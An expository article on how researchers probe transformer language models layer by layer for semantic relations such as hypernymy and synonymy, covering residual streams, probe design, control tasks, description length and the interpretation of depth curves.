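# Where language models encode relations and categories across their layers

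## What does it mean for a layer to encode a relation?

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given "A beagle is a kind of", a capable model ranks "dog" at or near the top. The prompt does not mention dogs, so the link between beagles and dogs has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and enter the computation somewhere between the input and the prediction.

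Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Pythia-70M, a very small model that the research group EleutherAI released for studies of this kind, has 6 layers, the smallest GPT-2 has 12, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32, and GPT-3 has 96. Anyone with access to an open model can record the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, change them, and see whether the model still answers "dog" when asked what kind of animal a beagle is. Researchers use this method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. At least in principle, it can show at what depth a model encodes the fact that a beagle is a dog, and whether a few layers encode it or many.

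### What a layer adds

The model cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word may be split into several, but each word of the beagle prompt can count as one here. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token's position, and the updated vector is that token's hidden state at that layer.

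A layer does this in two steps. The first is attention, in which several heads work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position it has access to, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors there in proportion to the weights. In a model that reads from left to right, a head at "of" has access to "beagle" and all the other earlier words, but nothing later. The second step is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, often four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention usually moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token, here "of",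 into one score for each token in its vocabulary.

Neither step overwrites the vector it receives. As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) puts it in plain terms, a layer adds to its input and does not replace it. For a single token, with aₖ for what attention adds in layer k and mₖ for what the MLP adds, the two steps are

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ

hₖ = h′ₖ + mₖ

Starting from the embedding h₀ and substituting layer by layer gives the state after layer n:

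hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the "residual stream". In their vocabulary, layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it, and whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer deletes it. They saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons that write roughly the negative of what they read. The stream is also the only route between components across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. If an early MLP adds something dog-like to the vector at "beagle", that addition can reach "of" only because it remains in the stream at "beagle" until an attention head copies it there.

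The sum leaves out normalisation, which the model applies to the vector before each step. For a fixed input, this roughly rescales the vector, so the contributions keep their identity but change their weight, as Barez and colleagues explain. If the stream grows with depth, an early contribution of constant size makes up a shrinking share of what late layers receive.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, gives a more serious reason for caution. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state after layer 10. The state after layer 20 is not the old state plus v, because every MLP, normalisation step and attention head in between responds nonlinearly to v. The note adds that even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, by giving all but the last a weight of zero. Such a sum exactly describes a computation that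 has already run, but only an experiment can show what the model would do if a researcher removed one term.

### Three things that go by the name of relational information

The vector at "beagle" may carry category information about that single word, such as that it denotes a dog and an animal. A left-to-right model computes the hidden states at "beagle" from only the words "A beagle", so those states, and any category information in them, are the same whether the sentence continues "is a kind of" or "barked at the postman".

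*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) instead studies the relation between two words that both appear in the input. Diera and Scherp gave three models sentences built on neutral templates such as "The word A relates to B" and "Consider A and B together". They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each sentence and trained a classifier to name the relation between the two words, or to report that there was none. The templates don't prompt the model to produce a more general word, so the experiment tests what a separate classifier can tell from the vectors about the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal".

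"Relation" can also mean the relation that a prompt requests. In "A beagle is a kind of", the last four words determine that "dog" is a good answer and "brown" a bad one. Work on editing facts in models usually uses the word in this sense. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for such edits, writes a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, where the relation is a phrase with a gap, as in ("Rome", "{} is located in", "Italy"). When a prompt puts the subject first, information about the requested relation cannot be in the subject's hidden states and must be at the words of the phrase or after them.

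Encoding a word's category is different from encoding its relation to another word. A model may encode good category information for "dog" and for "table" when there is no relation between the pair to find. The prompts "A beagle is a kind of" and "A beagle is smaller than a" produce the same hidden states at "beagle" but call for different relations. A classifier given information about both "dog" and "animal" might also infer from the two categories that one includes the other, even if no layer of the model compared them. So if the relation between two given words is easiest to classify at layer 16, a model completing "A beagle is a kind of" may still not retrieve "dog" at that layer, and the vector at "beagle" may not first become dog-like there.

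### WordNet and the relations it supplies

To score whether a layer encodes a relation, researchers need a list of correct answers, and most take it from WordNet, a lexical database of English. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes how the database groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, and links the sets by relations.

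| Relation | Example | Same in both directions? | Holds along a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (to the more general) | dog → animal | No, the reverse is hyponymy | Yes |
| Hyponymy (to the more specific) | dog → beagle | No, the reverse is hypernymy | Yes |
| Synonymy | happy → joyful | Yes | Within one sense of a word |
| Antonymy | happy → sad | Yes | No |
| Meronymy (whole to part) | body → leg | No, the reverse is holonymy | Not in general |
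| Holonymy (part to whole) | leg → body | No, the reverse is meronymy | Not in general |

A relation that holds in both directions is symmetric, and one that holds along a chain is transitive. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf, 2023) illustrates both properties with footwear. Sandals are shoes but shoes are not sandals, so the relation "is a type of" is asymmetric. Sandals are shoes and shoes are footwear, so sandals are footwear. The paper also describes property inheritance, which means that what is true of footwear should be true of sandals, though there are exceptions, as penguins are among birds. People do not always treat "is part of" as transitive. A handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, yet few people would call the handle a part of the house.

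Experimenters can test for these properties. If a layer encodes hypernymy, and not just that two words are related, then a classifier trained on that layer should switch its answer to hyponymy when the words are swapped. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, ran this test with word pairs from separate sentences and subtracted the score that the same classifier reached on random vectors. Their directionality score counts a pair only if the classifier names the correct relation in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B did best of the models they tried, scoring 0.18 for hypernymy out of a maximum of 1. To test transitivity, they trained the classifier only on direct links and tested it on longer chains. Scores fell as the chains grew, and at nine steps Llama's was below zero, meaning the classifier did worse than on random vectors. Their main results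 come from the last layer, where the hidden state mostly serves to predict the next token, so they don't show how much more of the structure is present in earlier layers.

WordNet has some quirks as an answer key. It lists "canine" and "domestic animal" directly above "dog", so "animal", the word most people would give, is an indirect hypernym. Its relations also connect senses of words, so researchers have to choose a sense for each word. Shani and colleagues used the first sense listed and warn that this is sometimes the wrong one. The label "hypernymy" is also used for both directions of the relation. Diera and Scherp list dog → animal as their example of a hypernym pair, but the example for their word-order test labels "The word animal relates to dog" as hypernymy. Anyone comparing results for "hypernymy" across papers therefore has to check which word came first.

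### Decodable, written, used

"Layer 20 encodes that a beagle is a dog" can mean three things. The fact may be decodable there, so that a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states from layer 20, can pick out the dogs. Layer 20 may have written the fact, meaning that its own contribution, a₂₀ or m₂₀, added dog-related information to the stream. Or the model may use the fact at layer 20, so that removing it from the state at that point would make "dog" a less likely completion.

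Suppose the MLP in layer 5 writes the category at "beagle", an attention head in layer 18 copies it to "of", and no later head attends to "beagle". A probe on the vector at "beagle" may still succeed at layer 30, even though layer 30 did not write the category and the model no longer uses it at that position. A probe can also miss information that is present, because a layer may write a fact in a form that a later MLP can decode but a simple probe cannot.

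Use is the hardest of the three claims to establish because it requires intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. They also point out that a successful intervention is little evidence that the model represents the concept only in the place tested. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and components, in forms nobody has identified.

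An experiment can intervene on a model's hidden state and still test only whether a relation can be decoded from it. Diera and Scherp switched selected features of the hidden state off, or injected them into neutral sentences, but they measured the effect on their probe's output rather than on the model's next token. They accordingly limit their claims to "probe-level causality". Their result helps show where the signal can be read, but not whether Llama needs it to complete a sentence about beagles.

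### A few layers or many

Diera and Scherp conclude that there are no special "relation layers". In their three models, the signal spreads broadly around the middle of the stack, and they describe hypernymy in particular as redundantly encoded. Much of the work on editing facts starts from the opposite assumption. ROME, for example, installs a new fact by changing one weight matrix in the MLP of one layer, which makes most sense if the fact is stored in one place. Benz and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is. In GPT-2 XL, they used causal tracing, a method for finding the layer on which a prediction most depends, on three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The method identified layers 16, 12 and 20. For two phrasings about the Space Needle in Seattle, it identified layers 18 and 14. These few examples come from a tool demonstration, so they show that the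 identified layer can change with the phrasing, but not how often it does.

The answer affects how people edit, monitor and explain models. If several layers supply a fact independently, an edit to one of them may leave the others in place, or may encode the new fact differently from the old one. Benz and colleagues, for example, used ROME at layer 17 to make the model answer that Elon Musk was born in Germany. When they translated the intermediate hidden states into words, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24, whereas in the unedited model the first trace of South Africa had appeared at layer 39. The edit changed the answer, apparently without revising the information the model had used before. Similarly, a probe used to monitor a model may be reading a copy of the information that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for probes that detect deceptive reasoning,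 where only an intervention can distinguish a real detection from a false alarm. An explanation that locates a fact in one layer will also be incomplete if other layers supply it too.

We cannot tell from probe results alone which of the two views is right. If layer 5 writes "dog" into the residual stream and no later layer deletes it, a probe can succeed at every layer from 5 to 32. A probe can also succeed over that range if twenty layers each write "dog". To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to stop layer 5 from writing. Probes at later layers would then fail if only layer 5 wrote "dog", but might still succeed if other layers wrote it too.

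## How is a relation read out of a layer, and when can the reading be trusted?

Probing is the most common way to look for a relation in a given layer. Researchers train a separate probe on each layer, so a 32-layer model yields 32 scores. The probes are easy to train, but a high score can come from several things other than the relation.

### From word pairs to a curve

The study by Diera and Scherp is typical. They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy) and another 1,000 pairs of unrelated words, such as "dog" and "table". They trained on 80% of the pairs, tested on the rest, and made sure no word appeared in both sets. They put each of the 5,000 pairs into three sentence templates, which produced 15,000 inputs.

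Researchers run each sentence through the model and record the hidden states after every layer. "The word dog relates to animal" has six words and so at least six vectors per layer, but the probe needs a single input. Diera and Scherp averaged the vectors. In a left-to-right model, only the vector at "animal" can reflect both "dog" and "animal", so averaging dilutes whatever the model has computed about the pair. Researchers can instead take the vector at one token, usually the last. This avoids the dilution but makes the result depend on what the model computes at that position.

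Next comes scaling. Diera and Scherp subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation (z-scoring), using means and deviations from the training sentences only, so that nothing about the test sentences leaked into the probe. The probe itself was a multinomial logistic regression. For a scaled vector x, it gives relation r the probability

p(r | x) = exp(aᵣ · x + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ · x + bₛ)

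where the sum runs over all five classes, including "unrelated". Each class has its own list of weights a and its own offset b, and training adjusts them to make the correct labels as probable as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, that comes to 5 × 4,097 = 20,485 adjustable numbers, fitted to roughly 12,000 training sentences. Even a linear probe therefore has plenty of room to memorise.

The last step is to plot test accuracy against depth. Diera and Scherp also summarise each curve by its highest point and by its centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy. The centre of mass can be misleading because it falls near the middle layer for any fairly flat curve. For example, if accuracy climbed steadily from 0.6 at the first of 32 layers to 0.8 at the last, the centre of mass would be at a depth of 0.53, even though the last layer was the best. The highest point can also mislead, because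 several layers may be nearly equal and a different test sample could put the peak at another one. Using the whole curve, with its confidence intervals, is safer than relying on either number.

### Combining two words

When both words are in the same sentence, the model can relate them before the probe is applied. Cao and colleagues took each word from a different sentence, partly because words that occur together might give the probe a shortcut. The probe then has to combine two vectors, w for the first word and v for the second, and how it combines them limits which relations it can detect.

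The simplest way to combine the word vectors w and v is to concatenate them. A linear probe then computes a · w + b · v + c, which is a score for the first word plus a score for the second, plus a constant. Suppose the probe should accept (beagle, dog) and (oak, tree) but reject (beagle, tree) and (oak, dog). Each word appears once in the correct pairs and once in the wrong pairs, in the same position, so the scores of the correct pairs have the same total as those of the wrong pairs. The probe therefore cannot give both correct pairs a positive score and both wrong pairs a negative one. It can learn that the first word should be specific and the second general, but not that the two should belong together.

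Taking the difference v − w has the same limitation, since it is equivalent to concatenation with b = −a. It suits a relation that corresponds to one fixed direction in the space, such as from specific to general. Without an offset, swapping the words flips the sign of the score. That is right for hypernymy, but synonyms should get the same score in either order.

The probe in Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues' *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020) takes both vectors, their difference and their element-wise product (the first coordinate of w times the first of v, and so on), and passes them through a hidden layer of 300 units. A nonlinear probe like this can match beagles to dogs and oaks to trees, but it can also memorise more than a linear probe can.

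Cao and colleagues used a bilinear score:

sᵣ = wᵀ Wᵣ v = Σᵢⱼ wᵢ (Wᵣ)ᵢⱼ vⱼ

The matrix Wᵣ holds one weight for every pairing of a coordinate of w with a coordinate of v. If coordinate 3 is high for dog breeds and coordinate 7 is high for the word "dog", a large weight in row 3, column 7 raises the score of (beagle, dog) but not of (beagle, tree). For a given first word, Wᵣᵀw is a direction, and the score measures how far v lies along it. Each first word therefore has its own boundary between words that are related to it in this way and words that aren't. The matrices can also represent the order of the words in a relation. If the hyponymy matrix is the transpose of the hypernymy matrix, swapping the words swaps the two scores. A symmetric matrix gives both orders the same score.

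For Llama 3.1 8B, each such matrix has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, weights. Cao and colleagues used the bilinear probe despite its size because they suspected that concatenation had contributed to earlier failures to find a general geometry of hypernymy. But F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) still stayed below 0.30 for all six relations at the last layer after they subtracted the score on random vectors, so the way the vectors were combined was evidently not the only obstacle.

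### Words the probe has already seen

If "animal" appears in the training pairs mostly as the more general word, a probe can learn to predict "hypernym" for any pair containing "animal". Researchers call this lexical memorisation. It inflates the score whenever training and test pairs share words.

Ravichander and colleagues measured how much shared words can matter. They used BERT, an older Google model that reads a sentence in both directions, and pairs built on nine general words, such as "bird", "vehicle" and "tool". Their wrong pairs were deliberately hard, joining a specific word to a general word from the same broad group, as "robin" and "insect" would be. When the general words had appeared in training and only the specific words were new, the probe reached 92.8%. When both words were new, it reached 58.5%, against 50% for guessing. Older word vectors that ignore context did about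 as well, at 58.2%. (Cao and colleagues' summary of this experiment has the words the wrong way round, with the general word as the new one.)

Ravichander and colleagues also trained a probe on the general word alone, and it scored 48.4%, no better than guessing. The successful probe therefore doesn't seem to have relied on which general words tend to be correct. More probably, it had learned to recognise members of each general category, so it could classify a new bird but not a member of a category missing from its training. If so, it found category information in the vector at "robin", but no general relation between specific and general words. Nine general words are very few from which to learn a general rule, though, so the low score on missing categories is weak evidence that BERT's vectors lack one.

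The remedy is to keep all forms of a word on the same side of the train-test split. Diera and Scherp did so, as did Cao and colleagues, who had to discard every pair whose words fell on different sides. Training a probe on only one word of each pair is a useful second check, because general words may resemble one another enough for a probe to classify a new one as general. If the unrelated pairs consist of random words like "dog" and "table", identifying general words could be enough to separate many of these pairs from the hypernym pairs.

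A probe may also depend on the sentence template. When Diera and Scherp tested their Llama probes on a template absent from training, "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, but accuracy at the best layer did not fall. They conclude that the new wording preserves the signal but disrupts the probe's calibration. A depth curve measured with one template could therefore look quite different with another.

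The model's own answers also depend on wording. Ravichander and colleagues tested BERT on 576 specific words, having it fill the blank after phrases like "A robin is a" with one of nine general words. BERT was correct for 67.5% of the words in the singular, 44.1% in the plural ("Robins are"), and only 36.6% in both. After "cars are", it ranked "trees" above "vehicles". Accuracy in the singular was 78.3% where Wikipedia contained the exact phrase "X is a Y", which led them to suggest that BERT might largely be retrieving phrases from its training text. Holding out words from a probe's training set can't control for what the model memorised during its own training.

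### Control tasks and selectivity

A score may also reflect the capacity of the probe more than the contents of the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. It uses the same sentences and the same set of labels, but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays fixed wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is assigned "verb", every "dog" counts as a verb. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising words and remembering their labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

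They tried this on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) with ELMo, a 2018 model built on a recurrent network.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

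On layer 1, the large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

For studies of depth, the comparison between layers matters more. A probe on layer 1 is slightly more accurate than one on layer 2 but clearly less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses that identity to guess the tag.

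There are reasons to be cautious about treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, as Barez and colleagues do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the control task is too unlike language, because "love" may be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so the best possible solver just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe ran on a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

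Changes in control-task accuracy can distort a curve of selectivity across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes have the most trouble identifying the input token around the middle of the network, and that the token's identity becomes partly readable again later. A control task that depends on word identity should therefore be hardest in the middle layers, so selectivity could peak there even if accuracy on the real task were the same at every layer. Plotting both selectivity and accuracy on the real task is better. *Where meaning lives* (2026) takes this approach for psycholinguistic features of words, giving one set of layer positions by selectivity and another by raw fit.

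A simpler option for relation probes is to split the data strictly by word, so that no test word appears in training. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words in its training data. With a strict split, control accuracy therefore falls to chance, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance, and memorised labels cannot raise the test score.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

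A probe can reach the same accuracy at two layers but need only a handful of examples to learn the relation at one and thousands at the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference as the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The message is shorter when the connection between states and labels is more regular.

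In one version, the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, using log₂K bits per label for K classes. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one. After each block, they retrain the probe on all the data sent so far. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits, so a label takes few bits when the probe confidently predicts it and many when the probe confidently predicts a different one.

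Take 80 word pairs, each labelled "hypernym" or "not". Without a probe, the labels cost 80 bits. In this invented example, the probe learns quickly from layer A and slowly from layer B:

| Labels sent | Probability of the correct label, layer A | Bits, layer A | Probability of the correct label, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Next 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
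| Next 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| Last 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

By the last block the probes are equally good, but layer B needs almost twice as many bits. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds the bits needed to encode the labels given those weights. The two versions agreed closely in Voita and Titov's experiments.

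On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tagging task and 91.9% on the control. That difference looks small, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. Description length, like accuracy but unlike selectivity, favored layer 1 over layer 2, where the real task took 103 kilobits. Word identity may still have helped at layer 1, since anything that makes tags easier to predict shortens the code. Description length measures how easily a probe can predict the tags, but a researcher still needs to test the probe on held-out words to find out what information it uses.

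### Reversing the pair

Swapping the two words in a pair shows whether a probe has learned the direction of a relation, and Cao and colleagues base their directionality score on this test. Diera and Scherp ran a similar test and included unrelated pairs as a control, since these should keep their label when swapped. Accuracy fell after the swap, much more for hyponymy than for hypernymy. The test only works if the probe has not already seen the reversed pairs, so Cao and colleagues kept only one order of each pair in their data.

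A probe can pass the reversal test without having learned the relation. A linear probe on concatenated vectors can learn only that the second word is more general than the first. It will then classify both orders of beagle and dog correctly, but it will also accept "beagle, furniture". Reversed pairs therefore have to be combined with mismatched pairs like those of Ravichander and colleagues, in which the general word is general enough but wrong. Unrelated pairs drawn at random include few such cases.

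### Scaling can reorder the layers

Before training a probe, a researcher may z-score each coordinate, leave the vectors raw, or divide each vector by its own length (per-sample L2 normalisation). This choice changes what the probe can easily use. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, which puts coordinates with small values at a disadvantage in raw vectors because they need larger weights to have the same effect. If hidden states grow with depth, the same penalty has a different effect at each layer. Dividing by length removes that growth, along with any information the length carried.

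In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bouwens reports that the order in which categories become decodable across layers depends heavily on how the vectors are scaled. Bouwens trained 128 probes on the layers of four instruction-tuned models to recognise which of 16 categories a prompt belonged to. The categories were kinds of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, rather than classes of things, such as dogs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rank agreement with the default z-scored version fell to 0.287 with raw vectors and 0.101 with per-sample normalisation.

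Part of the disagreement may be noise, since the study had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category. Bouwens calculates that, with 16 categories, the study could reliably detect only between-model correlations of about 0.65 or more, and therefore compares early, middle and late layers rather than exact positions. The two figures can't be assumed to apply to word relations, for which the effect may be smaller or larger. But they are a good reason to repeat a depth curve under more than one scaling before claiming, for example, that hypernymy peaks at layer 14 and synonymy at layer 17.

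### What a good score permits

Suppose a probe on layer 16 of Llama detects hypernymy between words absent from its training data, in a new template and in both orders. Suppose it also rejects "beagle, furniture", and the result holds when the scaling changes. The researcher can then say that a probe of that kind can decode hypernymy at layer 16.

A sharp rise in accuracy from layer 10 to layer 16 shows that a simple classifier can get to the relation more easily, but not that the layers in between supplied it. The embeddings already identify every word, and Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. In the extreme case, a probe on the embeddings could contain a copy of WordNet. Between layers 10 and 16, an MLP may have retrieved a fact, or attention may only have brought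 the vectors of two words together in one place. Conditional probing narrows the possibilities by measuring what one layer offers beyond another, but it also works on recorded hidden states, so it can't settle where the relation came from or whether Llama uses it.

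## At which depths can relations between words be read?

Early work concluded that language models process grammar in their lower layers and meaning in their higher ones. The best-known evidence came from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which tested the 24-layer version of BERT on eight labelling tasks, from tagging parts of speech to deciding which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). In one task, which is close to the relations discussed here, a probe classified the semantic relation between two nouns in a sentence.

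"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" trained a series of probes, starting with one on the embeddings and adding one more layer each time. Each probe used a weighted sum of its layers, and the paper credited any gain in score, Δ(ℓ), to the newly added layer ℓ. It also recorded which layers a probe weighted most heavily when it had all of them. On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference.

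For relations between nouns, the probe spread its weights almost evenly over the layers, so they had no such place in the order. Examples that the probe could not solve from the embeddings became solvable gradually across nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues could not say whether BERT represents these relations poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to locate in a particular layer. Diera and Scherp cite the paper for the view that lexical semantics emerges in the middle layers, but its result on relations fits better with their own conclusion that there are no relation layers.

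Even for the other tasks, the two measures gave different depths. Gains were often largest in layers 1 to 7, probably because a probe can classify the easy cases from shallow statistics, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The order could also differ in individual sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto as a city, and changed the label to sports team only after labeling it as the object of "smoked".

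De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. To study parts of speech more closely, they trained a probe on each of the 13 layers (counting the embeddings) of both models. All 26 probes labelled the same 85% of the test words correctly, so the differences between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words. On these, scores for small closed classes such as determiners levelled off after about six layers, while scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers. Probes on the second half of the layers confused verbs with determiners less often than probes on the first half, but confused nouns with adjectives more often. A single accuracy curve combines these gains and losses, so its peak may not be the best layer for any one kind of word.

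In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original probes and found no conclusive evidence for the separation into grammatical and semantic layers. They saw stronger regularities when they considered token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers.

The depths found in BERT may not carry over to models that process text from left to right. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) tracked the hidden states of 31 models across layers and measured where their overall geometry changes direction most sharply. This happened at an average depth of 0.56 in embedding models built like BERT and 0.78 in ordinary large language models. The study didn't measure relations, but given this difference, a relation that peaks halfway through BERT may not peak halfway through Llama.

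### Four relations in three models

Diera and Scherp applied the probing set-up described earlier to three left-to-right models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They report the following accuracies, where guessing would give 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M, mean / best layer | GPT-2, mean / best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, mean / best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
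| Hyponymy | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Accuracy rises with model size for every class. In the two smaller models, antonymy is easiest, followed by hyponymy, hypernymy and synonymy. Diera and Scherp report this order for all three models, but on Llama hypernymy has the lowest mean accuracy, 0.66 against 0.72 for synonymy, and the two are nearly equal at their best layers.

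Spelling may explain part of the antonymy score. WordNet contains many antonyms that share a stem, such as "possible" and "impossible", and a probe could learn to detect the prefix. Keeping the test words out of the training set would not prevent this, because new words have the same prefixes.

The gap between the mean across layers and the best layer matters more here than either number, because it limits how much the results can vary with depth. Diera and Scherp put the gap at 0.02 to 0.07, but their own figures give 0.09 for hypernymy on Llama, the largest in the table. Synonymy on Llama averages only 0.02 below its best layer, so at most about a fifth of the 32 layers can be 0.10 or more below it. This makes synonymy about equally easy to decode across most of the layers. For hypernymy, most layers could be 0.10 below the best. Diera and Scherp nevertheless single out hypernymy as redundantly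 encoded, which is odd, although they base that on interventions on sparse features and not on these curves.

Diera and Scherp find that the best layer varies between relations and models in no consistent order, with wide confidence intervals, and is least stable for synonymy. The true uncertainty is probably larger. Each relation has 200 test pairs, which the three templates turn into 600 sentences, and they seem to have resampled these sentences as if the three versions of a pair were independent. For an accuracy of 0.75, a 95% interval would extend about 0.03 either way with 600 independent sentences, which matches the published figure, but about 0.06 with 200.

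They also probed the outputs of attention and the MLP in each layer, before these were added to the residual stream. The full hidden state usually gave the best accuracy, but for hyponymy in Pythia and GPT-2, probes on attention's output did better. In Llama, the MLP's output gave somewhat better accuracy than attention's, while in the smaller models the two were mostly about equal. Accuracy dropped the most for synonymy when the probe used only one component's output.

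A relation that can be decoded from the output of one of Llama's MLPs may already have been decodable from the residual stream, because the MLP computes its output from that stream. To show that the MLP added information about the relation, one would have to compare the stream just before the MLP with the stream just after.

Similarity between word vectors gives a very different depth profile. Diera and Scherp measured cosine similarity without any template, at the embeddings, a middle layer and the last layer. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the embeddings and not at all afterwards. In GPT-2 and Llama, the vectors of nearly all words, related or not, came to point in almost the same direction, with a slight separation returning at Llama's last layer. Similarity alone thus reveals almost no relations in the middle layers, where Diera and Scherp locate most of the signal.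 A large component common to all the vectors could produce this effect by hiding smaller differences that a trained probe can still detect.

### What a centre of mass near 0.5 can show

Diera and Scherp's case for the middle layers rests mainly on the centre of mass, which is close to 0.5 for every relation in every model. With the layers numbered from 0 to L − 1 and aₗ for the accuracy at layer l, they define it as

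CoM = Σ l · aₗ / Σ aₗ

and divide by L − 1 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. As noted earlier, any fairly flat curve has its centre near the middle. A symmetrical hump gives exactly 0.50, and so does a symmetrical dip.

Tenney and colleagues used a different summary, the expected layer, which weights each layer by the gain it brings instead of by its accuracy:

E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

They took the gains from their cumulative probes, but the same formula works on the rises in an ordinary accuracy curve. Applied to some invented curves over 32 layers, the two summaries come apart:

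| Accuracy curve | Centre of mass | Depth weighted by gains |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50 | Undefined |
| Steady climb from 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.60, then 0.75 from layer 6 onwards | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 0.60, then 0.75 from layer 25 onwards | 0.52 | 0.81 |

In the last two rows, the relation becomes easier to decode at opposite ends of the model, but the centre of mass barely moves. If accuracy stays between 0.60 and 0.75, the centre must lie between 0.47 and 0.53. Even if accuracy climbs steadily from chance (0.20) to 0.75 at the last layer, the centre is only 0.60.

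Weighting layers by their gains in accuracy can produce a meaningless average if accuracy falls at some layers, as it often does near the top of a model, because those layers get negative weights. Tenney and colleagues mostly avoided this by giving the probe access to all the earlier layers. De Vries and colleagues point out that any single centre matches the peak only when the distribution is roughly bell-shaped.

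A centre of mass near 0.5 is therefore very weak evidence that these relations are concentrated in the middle layers. Together with the small gaps between the mean score across layers and the best layer's score, it better supports the claim that a linear probe can decode most of these relations at most depths. This claim is least certain for hypernymy on Llama.

### Swapping the words

At the embedding layer, a probe on averaged hidden states cannot distinguish a pair from its reverse. "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" contain the same words, so their embeddings have the same average. Order can affect the average only after attention has made the second word's hidden state depend on the first.

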